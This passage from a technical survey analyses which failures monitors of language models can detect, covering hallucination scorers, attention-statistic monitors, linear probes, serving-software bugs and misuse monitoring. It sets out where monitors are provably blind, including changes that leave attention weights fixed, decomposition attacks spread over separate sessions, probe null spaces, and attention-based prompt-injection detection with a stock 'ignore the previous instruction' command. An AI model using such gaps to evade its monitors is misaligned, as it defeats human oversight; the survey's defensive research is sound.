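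The judge plays no part in defining the cells, so it can be used to test the table. If the table is right, the judge and a consistency scorer should disagree mostly about Entrenched and Knotted errors. For Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, 72% of their disagreements fell in those two cells. But 70% fell in Confabulation for GPT-4o on the same questions, and about 80% did for Gemini on TriviaQA. All three detector families should detect errors in that cell, so the GPT-4o and Gemini results don't support the table.

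The other test uses labels that come with the questions. Chauhan predicted that errors about obscure subjects would be Confabulation, and this was the largest cell for all three models, with 38% to 50% of the questions. Questions about famous subjects fell mostly in Entrenched, as predicted, but there were only 45 of them, and only Llama's results differed clearly from those for moderately famous subjects. Questions with no answer also fell mostly in Entrenched, at 62% to 72%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, however, the chosen consistency scorer gave every unanswerable question the same value, so only token probability determined the cell. The labels support the table better than the judge does, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the twelve rows of results.

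### Questions that nobody can answer

In DECK, all three scorer families fell to about chance on the unanswerable questions. The best AUROC was 0.587 for Llama and 0.528 for each of the other two models, and 13 of the 15 scorers were below 0.5 for GPT-4o. A short program counted a response as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" and as a fabrication otherwise, and it counted between 88% and 93% of the responses as fabrications.

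Chauhan calls this a "universal blind spot" of the three families and argues that they fail there by construction. If a model confidently repeats the same fabrication, its answers are consistent and its token probabilities are high, so neither check catches the error, and a judge with the same knowledge gap has no basis for flagging it.

The responses still contain the information a monitor needs. The program assigns the labels by looking for phrases in the text, so any monitor that reads the text could run the same program and make no mistakes. One of the scorers, which uses the probability that the model gives to its own answer being true, also contained a usable signal. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.331, well below chance. Reversing the score gives 0.669, and by the earlier formula TV is then at least 0.19. But it is hard to know when to reverse the score, because on TriviaQA its AUROC was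 0.675 without reversal.

Chauhan then tested whether Llama's activations did better, using a linear probe trained on right and wrong TriviaQA answers. The probe's input was the hidden vector at the last token of each response.

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC on new TriviaQA answers | AUROC on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

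After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.51. Chauhan treats this as weak evidence of a signal rather than a usable detector.

By the injectivity theorem, the final vector almost surely determines the text, and the text determines the label, so the information was almost surely present at the last layer even though the probe failed there. The probe more likely failed because the direction it learned from trivia questions doesn't carry over to unanswerable ones. Probes trained on the unanswerable questions were at chance at every layer, but they had only 18 correct responses to learn from.

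*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) considers a different measured quantity, the sentence embedding, which is a vector that a separate network computes to summarize a text. Training places texts with similar words and framing close together whether or not they are true, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" get similar embeddings as answers to a question about Australia's capital. Marín predicts that the angles between embeddings can't separate such errors from correct answers, but calls this a working hypothesis because nobody has proved it for all such networks. This limitation would be a readout gap, because the embeddings of the two answers still differ.

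### Four ways to retrieve the wrong answer

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by the step at which retrieving an answer goes wrong. In one question, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chooses Clapton, perhaps because it associates the label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

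They describe this as a competition between "keys", which are associations that each lead to an answer. For a question $x$ and its surrounding context $z$, the probability of answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid z,x)=\sum_k P(k\mid z,x)\,P(y\mid z,x,k).$$

The first factor is the probability that the model uses key $k$, and the second is the probability that this key produces the answer $y$. An error can come from either factor, which gives four regimes:

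- **Knowledge deficit:** even with the right key, the model finds the right and the wrong answer about equally likely.
- **Wrong knowledge:** the right key leads firmly to the wrong answer.
- **Context distraction:** the right key would give the right answer, but something in the prompt makes a wrong key more likely.
- **Unstable inference:** several keys are about equally likely, so the answer changes from one sample to the next.

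Tong and colleagues expect uncertainty scores and detectors that read internal representations to work best for knowledge deficits and unstable inference. A model with wrong knowledge can give the same wrong answer confidently each time, so detecting that error calls for comparison with outside evidence. To detect context distraction, they remove an influential keyword and measure how the model's preference changes. Removing "Warner Bros. Records" could shift the preference toward the answer that the All-Stars clue supports. If the model had answered correctly, removing the decisive clue would tend to leave it with no clear preference.

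Context distraction accounted for 57% of the errors on questions about scientists whose facts the model demonstrably knew. On these questions, the keyword detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.730 for the best detector based on internal representations and 0.593 for the best uncertainty score. On the full set of scientist questions, distraction accounted for 35% of errors, and the keyword detector's AUROC fell to 0.794. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best representation detector had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.747 for the keyword detector.

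TriviaQA fits the scheme badly. The keyword detector had its best result there, 0.949, while the best detector that compares answers with evidence reached 0.823. Under the scheme, the evidence detector should have done better, because 48% of the errors were wrong knowledge and only 11% were context distraction.

Tong and colleagues assign each error to a regime after it occurs, using a test of what the model knows and the model's repeated answers. They call these labels "retrospective analytical annotations" and warn against reading too much into them. The labels don't establish what happened inside the model and aren't meant for choosing a detector for a new case. The percentages are not strictly comparable between datasets because the tests differ. An engineer who wants to find a coverage gap before any failure occurs needs questions they can answer from the system's design.

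### A sorting procedure

For any proposed failure class, the engineer can imagine a failing run and ask what single change would have prevented the failure. The table applies this test to the wrong booking. We assume the monitor reads the activations of one run just before the random draw, and we call that moment its reading point.

| A change here would have prevented the failure | Wrong booking | What the activations can show |
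|---|---|---|
| Weights or input | The model misread the message | Possibly the failure itself |
| Random draw | An unlikely date came up | The risk, but not the outcome |
| Facts absent from the input | The calendar was out of date | Only how common the problem is for such inputs |
| Software after the reading point | The converter changed the date | Nothing, unless the fault shares a cause with the activations |
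| Another run or model | A second assistant moved the booking | Only what the input reveals about the other run |

One formula covers all five rows. Write $a$ for the activations and $F=1$ for a failure. No score computed from $a$ ranks runs better than

$$r(a)=P(F=1\mid a),$$

the share of failures among runs with those activations. If this share is the same for all runs, every monitor that reads only $a$ is at chance. If it varies, a monitor can exploit the variation and nothing else.

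The injectivity theorem implies that the final vector is missing no information about failures that depend only on the weights and the input, so whether a monitor can detect the failures in the first row depends on the type of monitor. This row also includes learned false associations and harmful acts that the model endorses, for which the activations may contain no sign of conflict.

Real failure classes often mix several causes, and the engineer should separate them. Suppose 60% of wrong bookings come from misreadings and 40% from outdated calendars, and that in the calendar cases the model's inputs match those of correct runs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a monitor that catches every misreading flags only 5% of the calendar errors. Its overall detection rate can't exceed $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.05$, or 62%. An engineer who saw only this figure might keep trying to improve a monitor that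 already catches every misreading.

### Facts missing from the input

The outdated calendar is like the pharmacy's changed hours in the previous section. The model receives the same input whether or not the calendar still matches the clinic's diary, so its activations have the same distribution in both cases. The identical-inputs proof therefore shows that none of the three families of monitor can detect the failure.

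A monitor can still learn which inputs tend to be unreliable. Suppose calendars are wrong in 1% of bookings at clinics that update them continuously and in 10% at clinics that update them overnight. If the input names the clinic, a probe could learn to give higher scores to bookings at the clinics that update overnight. A list of those clinics would work just as well. To find the individual errors, the system has to check the live diary.

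Missing facts can also result from a bug in the software that prepares the input. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change, according to Anthropic's account quoted in Willison (2026), was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

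If two sessions differ only in the reasoning that was deleted, the model's later activations can't show whether that reasoning contained a fact the model needed. A monitor might still detect that the software deleted reasoning it should have kept, because a conversation with its reasoning removed is an unusual input.

### The random draw

As the previous section showed, the activations before a draw can reveal the risk of a bad token, but not which runs will produce one. Suppose that half of 100,000 runs have a 2% risk and the other half have a 0.1% risk. A perfect monitor of risk flags the first half. It catches 1,000 of the 1,050 failures, a detection rate of 95%, but also flags 49,000 of the 98,950 sound runs, a false alarm rate of 50%. Its AUROC is about 0.73. More training can't improve this, because the expected share of failures among runs flagged before the draw is the average of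 their risks. If no run has a risk above 2%, at least 98% of the alarms will, on average, be for sound runs.

Such an alarm can still be useful, since the system could respond by choosing the most probable token instead of sampling one. A monitor can also wait until the model has selected a token, as DECK's token-probability scorers do when they use that token's probability.

*MarginGate* (2026) measured how sharply the internal state changes when a token is selected by comparing runs of the same request in different batches, where small rounding differences can change which of two leading tokens is selected. The difference between the two runs' stored keys and values stayed small and steady until the runs selected different tokens, then jumped at least twelvefold in all five models tested. A monitor that reads the activations one token later must still determine whether the selected token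 was a mistake. If the user's message says the 14th and the model samples the 21st, the later activations might reflect the conflict. But if the model was guessing between two dates and nothing in the text favours either, the later activations give no basis for preferring one.

Recomputing each token choice from its random numbers closes the gap more directly. Most serving software adds a random number to each token's score and selects the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed, the model and the settings can recompute the choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks outputs this way. In its experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and most of the rest came down to two or three candidates. The experiments also included a simulated bug that replaced the proper draw 1% of the time with a random choice among the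 leading tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected the bug from a modest number of tokens. On a larger model served on mixed hardware, the version that chose between the top two tokens was hard to separate from rounding differences until the method gave more weight to rare large deviations.

Karvonen and colleagues also explain why checks on internal states "fundamentally cannot verify the sampling process itself". Such a check confirms that the activations match the text, but a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and obtain valid activations.

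### Faults in the serving software

By the causal-graph argument, a fault after the reading point is invisible to the monitor unless the fault and the activations share a cause.

Anthropic had a bug of this kind in 2025, one of three that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the serving software narrows the choice to the most probable tokens before it draws one. The chips ran parts of this calculation at different levels of precision, so two operations could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and removing it in late August 2025 exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could work in one request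 and fail in the next.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company fixed the bug by switching to an exact method.

A probe on the hidden vectors before each draw would have read vectors from a computation that was working correctly. Even here, the proof doesn't quite give a TV of zero, because the approximate method went wrong only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and batch size also affects rounding inside the network. The activations before the draw might contain a faint trace of the conditions that triggered the bug, and activations after it could contain a stronger one.

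Of the other two bugs, one sent some requests to servers set up for a longer context window, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A different server configuration can change the activations themselves, so the causal-graph argument doesn't apply. The other bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. To classify it, an engineer would have to know whether the error occurred before or after the last hidden vector.

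"Software fault" is too broad to be a useful failure class. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs that had lowered output quality without an error message in two popular serving programs. About half were in the model's own code or in the low-level routines that carry out its arithmetic. Another 19% were numerical precision problems, which can arise inside the network or after it. In one case, a mistake in the attention code reduced a model's score on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers pursued wrong explanations for months before finding it.

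Bugs inside the network do change the activations, and Gu and colleagues use this to find them. Their system runs the same prompts through the suspect program and a trusted one. For each component, it divides the suspect program's deviation from a high-precision run by the deviation that ordinary rounding causes in the trusted program. The bug is probably in the earliest component where this ratio stays high. The system identified the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases.

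The trusted program supplies information that an ordinary monitor lacks. If someone built an anomaly score from activations recorded on a server that already had the bug, the score would treat the bug's effects as normal.

### Harm spread over several runs or models

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses the term *direct harm* for cases where a single message is enough to reveal a harmful purpose. In a decomposition attack, the purpose is clear only from several messages taken together, and the attacker may mix in unrelated harmless requests. If all the messages are in one conversation, later activations can draw on earlier messages through attention, so a monitor that reads to the end may have the evidence it needs. If the attacker opens a new session for each message, the activations in each session depend on only that message.

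This gap can be complete, as in an invented case where every user has two sessions about the same building. Half of the ordinary users are locksmiths who ask about the locks both times, and the other half are security managers who ask about the guards' shifts both times. A burglar asks about the locks in one session and the shifts in the other, in random order and in the same wording as the others. Any single session has a 50% chance of being about locks, whether the user is ordinary or a burglar, so TV for one session is zero and a monitor that scores each session alone can't do better than chance. TV for the two sessions together is 1, because only burglars ask about both.

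This is consistent with the earlier result that a TV of zero stays zero for any number of independent runs. The burglar's sessions are dependent, since the topic of the first determines the topic of the second.

Real requests are less balanced, so a monitor may pick up some evidence from individual sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detection improves when a monitor pools a user's history. This requires the company to trace all the requests to one user, and an attacker who spreads them over unconnected accounts or several companies' models prevents this pooling.

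The same reasoning applies to several models working together. When the second assistant moves the dental appointment, the change isn't in the first assistant's input, so a monitor on the first assistant can't detect it until a message or an updated calendar shows it. A separate monitor on the second assistant may not help, because moving an appointment is ordinary. A single monitor that receives both actions can detect the conflict, and a shared log of bookings would be enough for that.

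## Checking a monitor built on attention statistics

An attention monitor cannot detect anything that changes the model's answer without changing the attention weights the monitor reads. The equations for a single head show where such changes can occur.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector of token $j$ as it enters a layer. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get the token's query, key and value:

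$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

As described earlier, the head turns the scores $\tau q_i^\top k_j$ into weights $p_{ij}$ and averages the values with those weights. A fourth matrix $W_O$ converts the result back to the size of the residual stream:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} p_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A head's attention weights don't depend on its $W_V$ or $W_O$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes which tokens a head moves information from as "completely separable" from what information it moves.

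The values can matter a lot. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of the transformed value vectors in BERT, an older language model. Within a head, these lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. Separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage, received very large weights, but their vectors were so short that they contributed little to the output.

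Most monitors don't keep all the weights. They reduce them to a few statistics, each of which discards something more.

| Statistic | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The largest weight, $\max_j p_{ij}$ | Which token has that weight |
| Entropy | $-\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$ | Which tokens have the large weights |
| Share on the source text | The sum of $p_{ij}$ over the source tokens | Which part of the source the head uses |
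| Sink score of token $j$ | The average weight that $j$ receives from later tokens | Which later tokens attend to it |

Suppose a document lists a shop's opening hours for Tuesday and Wednesday, and an attention head divides its attention between the two entries. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the same concentration, entropy and total attention on the source, so a monitor of these statistics can't detect when the head attends mostly to the wrong day. This is a readout gap if the system stores the weights, because a better readout could check which entry has the larger weight.

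### A change that leaves every weight fixed

Keeping all the weights doesn't help if the failure is in the values. Take a change $\delta$ to one token's vector that the query and key matrices ignore but the value matrix does not:

$$W_Q\delta = 0, \qquad W_K\delta = 0, \qquad W_V\delta \neq 0 .$$

Adding $\delta$ to $x_j$ leaves the token's query and key unchanged, so every attention weight in the head stays the same, as does any statistic computed from those weights. The head's output at token $i$ still changes by $p_{ij}W_O W_V\delta$, which is nonzero unless $W_O$ maps $W_V\delta$ to zero.

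For a small example, let each vector have two entries. The key is the first entry and the value is the second. The current token has a query of 1 and, for simplicity, attends only to two earlier tokens, whose vectors are $(2.197, +1)$ and $(0, -1)$. With $\tau=1$ the scores are 2.197 and 0. Since $e^{2.197}$ is 9 and $e^0$ is 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Now reverse the sign of both values:

| | Weights | Values | Output | Entropy |
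|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.1 | +1, −1 | 0.8 | 0.325 nats |
| After | 0.9, 0.1 | −1, +1 | −0.8 | 0.325 nats |

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If the model approves a payment when the output is positive and refuses when it is negative, a change in the output's sign can reverse the decision without changing the monitor's reading.

Many such changes are possible in real heads. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries and the head's queries and keys have 128 each, the two matrices impose at most 256 conditions on $\delta$. The changes that satisfy all of them form a space of at least 3,840 dimensions.

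Keeping the attention weights of all the heads in a layer fixed is harder. With 32 heads, the query matrices alone can impose 4,096 conditions, which may leave no dimensions free to change. But an earlier token's query doesn't affect the current token's weights, so if the monitor reads only the current token's weights in this layer, a change to an earlier token only has to leave that earlier token's keys the same. In Llama-3-8B, the 32 heads share eight sets of keys, so there are at most 1,024 conditions and at least 3,072 dimensions remain.

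Models normally rescale each vector before they compute queries, keys and values, which complicates the proof. Adding something to one part of a vector makes the whole vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the other parts, including the part that determines the key. The conditions on $\delta$ must therefore hold for the rescaled vector. The sign reversal in the example meets them if the rescaling depends only on length, because $(2.197, +1)$ and $(2.197, -1)$ are equally long. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) studies this interference and reports that, in models trained to do addition, artificially changing the lengths of the vectors by up to about 10% made attention jump to a different token about 1% of the time.

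In a trained model, the key matrix may map a change to nearly zero rather than exactly zero. If no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, no weight changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, which is about 2% for $\varepsilon=0.01$. A shift that small could easily be hidden by the differences between sound runs. TV would then be small rather than zero, and the engineer would have to measure how much sound runs vary.

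### How far the proof reaches

The proof covers only one layer, because the next layer computes its queries and keys from the altered residual stream. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix one layer writes with by the matrix a later layer reads with to measure how much of the first layer's output the later one uses. They did this for small models without MLPs, but in a full transformer, an MLP can turn a change that would not have affected the next layer's keys into one that does.

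A strict gap therefore remains in two situations. In the first, the failure arises after the last attention weights the monitor reads. Even a monitor of every head in every layer doesn't read the last layer's value vectors, the last MLP or the conversion to probabilities. Suppose a software bug corrupts the stored value vectors in the last layer but leaves the keys intact. The first affected token can then be wrong even though every attention weight in the model is correct. Because no layer follows, the bug can influence later attention weights only through the tokens that the software selects.

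The other situation is a change that also has no effect on the queries and keys of any later layer. An engineer could test for this by inserting the change into a recorded run and comparing the attention weights in each later layer with those from the original run.

Most ordinary mistakes fit neither description. When a model misreads one message and correctly reads another, the two texts differ, so we should expect at least some attention weights to differ too. The proof doesn't show that an attention monitor would miss the misreading. Whether the monitor could detect it depends on how much evidence the weights contain.

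### Sharp attention and wrong answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that a model is more trustworthy when its attention is sharp. They used three models that answer questions about images: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For each layer, they averaged the attention on each image patch over all heads and all answer tokens. They then calculated the entropy of the resulting map and counted its separate areas of focus.

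Across 3,090 questions, whether the answer was right had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of areas and −0.012 with entropy, neither distinguishable from zero. But the models did rely on the patches they attended to. When the researchers masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma.

These results are compatible because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. When LLaVA was shown a picture of three baseball players, its attention formed three separate areas, but it gave "Four" a probability of 0.92. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues inspected, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. Attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct cases, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. Sharper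 attention is thus a good sign for some questions and a bad sign for others, and pooling the questions hides whatever signal it gives.

LLaVA's attention contains information about whether an answer is wrong, so the correlation of 0.001 doesn't show an information gap. Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the model's attention maps from all 32 layers, using yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The network reached an AUROC of 0.725, so by the earlier formula TV is at least 0.26. The maps were averages over heads and tokens, and averaging can't add information, so the full attention weights must contain at least as much. Entropy and the number of areas were weak summaries of those weights, with AUROCs of about 0.50 on the same questions.

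A probe on a single hidden state reached 0.956 for LLaVA at the best layer, well above the 0.725 from attention. That large an advantage doesn't extend to every model. The best probe reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. An attention detector that kept the heads separate might also score higher than 0.725.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. Judging by the attention weights for one negative film review, the word "waste" was largely responsible for the network's prediction. But they found very different weights that emphasized "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. They argued that the original weights therefore couldn't reliably explain the prediction.

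Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so weights that a researcher inserts for one review don't show that any trained model would attend that way. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. They trained complete models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, but these weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

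They then supplied different sets of attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the models trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words mattered. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the same adversarial training failed to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

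Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights when the text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. The value vectors are then linearly dependent, so different weights can give the same output. With values of 1, 0 and −1, for example, weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) both give 0. They proposed analysing only "effective attention", the part of the weights that influences the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) revises effective attention so that its weights still sum to one.

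In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected that the proof allows weights that a head could never compute, because a head computes its weights from queries and keys of limited size. They constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each film review in a sample, and the head could not have produced any of them. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, though still not unique.

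The debate over whether attention explains a model's output is about different attention weights that lead to the same output. A coverage gap requires the reverse, the same weights with different outputs, so neither side's results prove a gap or rule one out. The results are more relevant to false alarms, because an unusual attention pattern may have no effect on the answer. A monitor also needs only a statistic that differs between failing and sound runs, not an explanation of the output.

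### Which failures attention detectors suit

Attention statistics are a natural choice for detecting failures that change how much the model uses a known part of its input, such as answers that depart from the supplied documents. *AggTruth* (2025) builds its detector using only newly generated tokens' attention to the source passage.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, combined the probability of each token with the model's attention to its input. They compared this method with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. On questions about passages that contradict themselves, the attention method had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen-2.5-7B, against 0.47 for semantic entropy. A score based only on token probabilities was at chance, so the attention must have supplied the signal. The researchers set the balance between probability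 and attention on the same benchmarks, which may have raised the result somewhat. When the model lacked the facts to answer, semantic entropy did better than the attention method, because the sampled answers varied widely.

Attention can also reveal some errors of knowledge. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on the highest sink scores in each head. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. The classifier did better than six other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs between about 0.76 and 0.90. The datasets included trivia questions without source text. But each classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset, so these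 scores don't show how well it would handle a new kind of question.

The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, although it received only attention weights. Weights and values evidently tend to vary together in real runs, so monitoring the weights provides some indirect evidence about the values. The value-change proof applies to failures that break this connection. Binkowski and colleagues caution that the pattern is a correlation and doesn't appear in every layer.

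Injected instructions are another suitable class. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the model will read. *Attention Tracker* (2024) uses what it calls the "distraction effect", in which certain heads shift attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) applies the method to recent Qwen and Gemma models. It selects 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma by comparing 30 normal sentences with 30 that contain a simple command to ignore the previous instruction. The score is one minus these heads' average attention to the trusted instruction.

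The original method is supposed to work in new domains without retraining. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests that claim with an agent in a realistic setting and proposes a small trained classifier in place of the original's single threshold.

The distraction effect is a poor way to detect false information that contains no command. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the account number. The model has to attend to the account number anyway, and it still follows the user's instruction. If the false number is as plausible as the real one and the rest of the input is the same, the identical-inputs proof applies, and no monitor of the model's internal activity can detect the fraud.

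The model's design can also limit the attention data available to a monitor. The Qwen model in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* has full attention in only ten layers, one in every four, so the detector gets no ordinary attention weights from the rest. The fastest attention software doesn't return the weights even where they exist, so the researchers had to use a slower method that does.

A monitor that also records activations can recover the information about values that attention weights leave out. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) represent a run as a network of tokens linked by attention, with features from both the weights and the activations. They prove that their detector can reproduce earlier attention-based scores, and it consistently outperformed other leading methods in their experiments.

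## Checking a probe trained on activations

Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so a probe on the stream can detect a change in a head's value vectors even when every attention weight stays the same. By the injectivity theorem, the final vector at the last token also almost surely retains all the information in the text. Most of what a probe misses is therefore information that the activations contain but the probe doesn't read, and what it misses depends on the direction it learns in training.

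### The part of a vector that a probe ignores

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the $d$ entries of a hidden vector $h$:

$$s(h)=w^\top h+b=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_dh_d+b .$$

We can split any hidden vector into a part that points along the weight vector $w$ and a part $h_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$h=\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w+h_\perp,\qquad w^\top h_\perp=0 .$$

A linear probe's score, $w \cdot h + b$, depends only on the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $w$. For example, if $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $h=(2,1)$, the score is 10. Adding $(4,-3)$ to $h$ gives $(6,-2)$, and the score is still $18-8=10$. Adding ten times as much to the original $h$ gives $(42,-29)$, which also scores 10. Both changes lie in the probe's null space.

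Most failures won't lie exactly in the null space. If activations in failing runs differ from those in sound runs by a vector $\delta$ on average, the average score differs by $w^\top\delta$, which depends on the angle between $\delta$ and $w$. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A failure unrelated to the probe's training would then move the score about 1.6% as far as an equally large change along $w$. Trained networks don't use directions at random, so real overlaps can be much larger.

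A probe with a hidden layer can draw curved boundaries, but it may still have a null space. If its first layer has 64 units, it reduces a vector of 4,096 entries to 64 weighted sums, so the vector can change in at least 4,032 independent directions without affecting any of those sums.

### A failure that logistic regression cannot learn

Engineers usually fit a linear probe by logistic regression, which chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average loss over runs. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for a failing run and $\log(1+e^{s})$ for a sound one. For some failure classes, the fitted $w$ is zero even though the hidden vector determines which runs fail.

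Suppose a user asks an assistant to flip a lamp's switch. Let $x_1$ be +1 if the lamp was on before the assistant acted and −1 if it was off, and define $x_2$ the same way for the lamp's state afterwards. The run fails when $x_1 = x_2$, because the lamp's state hasn't changed. All four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally common.

| Before, $x_1$ | After, $x_2$ | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
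| +1 | +1 | Failure | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | Failure | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | Sound | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | Sound | 0 |

With weights $(a,c)$, the two kinds of failing run score $b+(a+c)$ and $b-(a+c)$, which average to $b$. The loss curve is convex (it bends upward), so the average loss at two scores on either side of $b$ is higher than the loss at $b$. The same holds for the sound runs, which score $b+(a-c)$ and $b-(a-c)$. Any nonzero weights therefore increase the loss. The best probe has $w=(0,0)$ and $b=0$, and it gives every run a failure probability of 0.5, no matter how much training data we add.

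Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that when the average vector is the same in every class, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. For the loss used in logistic regression, the converse also holds. They use this result to erase concepts from a model's representations by making the class averages equal. After they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could recover it only at chance level. A separate logistic regression still identified the person's profession 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before the erasure.

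Equal averages also give every linear score the same mean in both classes, but the alarm rates can still differ. In the lamp example, suppose an engineer ignores the fitted weights and raises an alarm whenever $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1. This happens only for (+1, +1), so the monitor catches half the failures and raises no false alarms. Its AUROC is still 0.5, because half the failing runs score above all the sound runs and the other half score below them. A second alarm for sums below −1 would catch the remaining failures.

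An AUROC of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove a coverage gap. An information gap always produces an AUROC of 0.5, but in this example the failing and sound vectors don't overlap, so TV is 1. Every linear score still has an AUROC of 0.5 because the scores in both classes are symmetric around $b$. The engineer has to plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate, especially where false alarms are rare, to see that a usable threshold exists.

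### One fitted probe and all linear probes

If hidden vectors have different distributions in failing and sound runs, some linear probe can tell the runs apart better than chance. This follows from a theorem that Cramér and Wold published in 1936. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) states that two distributions of vectors are equal if their projections onto every line are equal. So if the distributions differ, some weight vector gives scores whose distributions also differ. The share of scores above some threshold must then differ between failing and sound runs, and the probe can use that threshold, with the sign reversed if necessary.

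A failure class is thus a coverage gap for every linear probe on a vector only if it is an information gap for that vector. An engineer could make three claims about a class, each of which needs its own proof:

| Claim | What would prove it |
|---|---|
| This fitted probe can't detect the class | The score $w^\top h$ has the same distribution in failing and sound runs |
| Logistic regression can't learn the class, even with labelled examples of it | The average of $h$ is the same in failing and sound runs |
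| No linear probe can detect the class at any threshold | The whole vector $h$ has the same distribution in failing and sound runs |

*Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) quotes a later, stronger version of the theorem. It applies to distributions whose extreme values are rare enough, a condition that bounded activations meet. If two such distributions differ, they differ along nearly every direction. In the lamp example, the only exceptions are the directions that use $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone.

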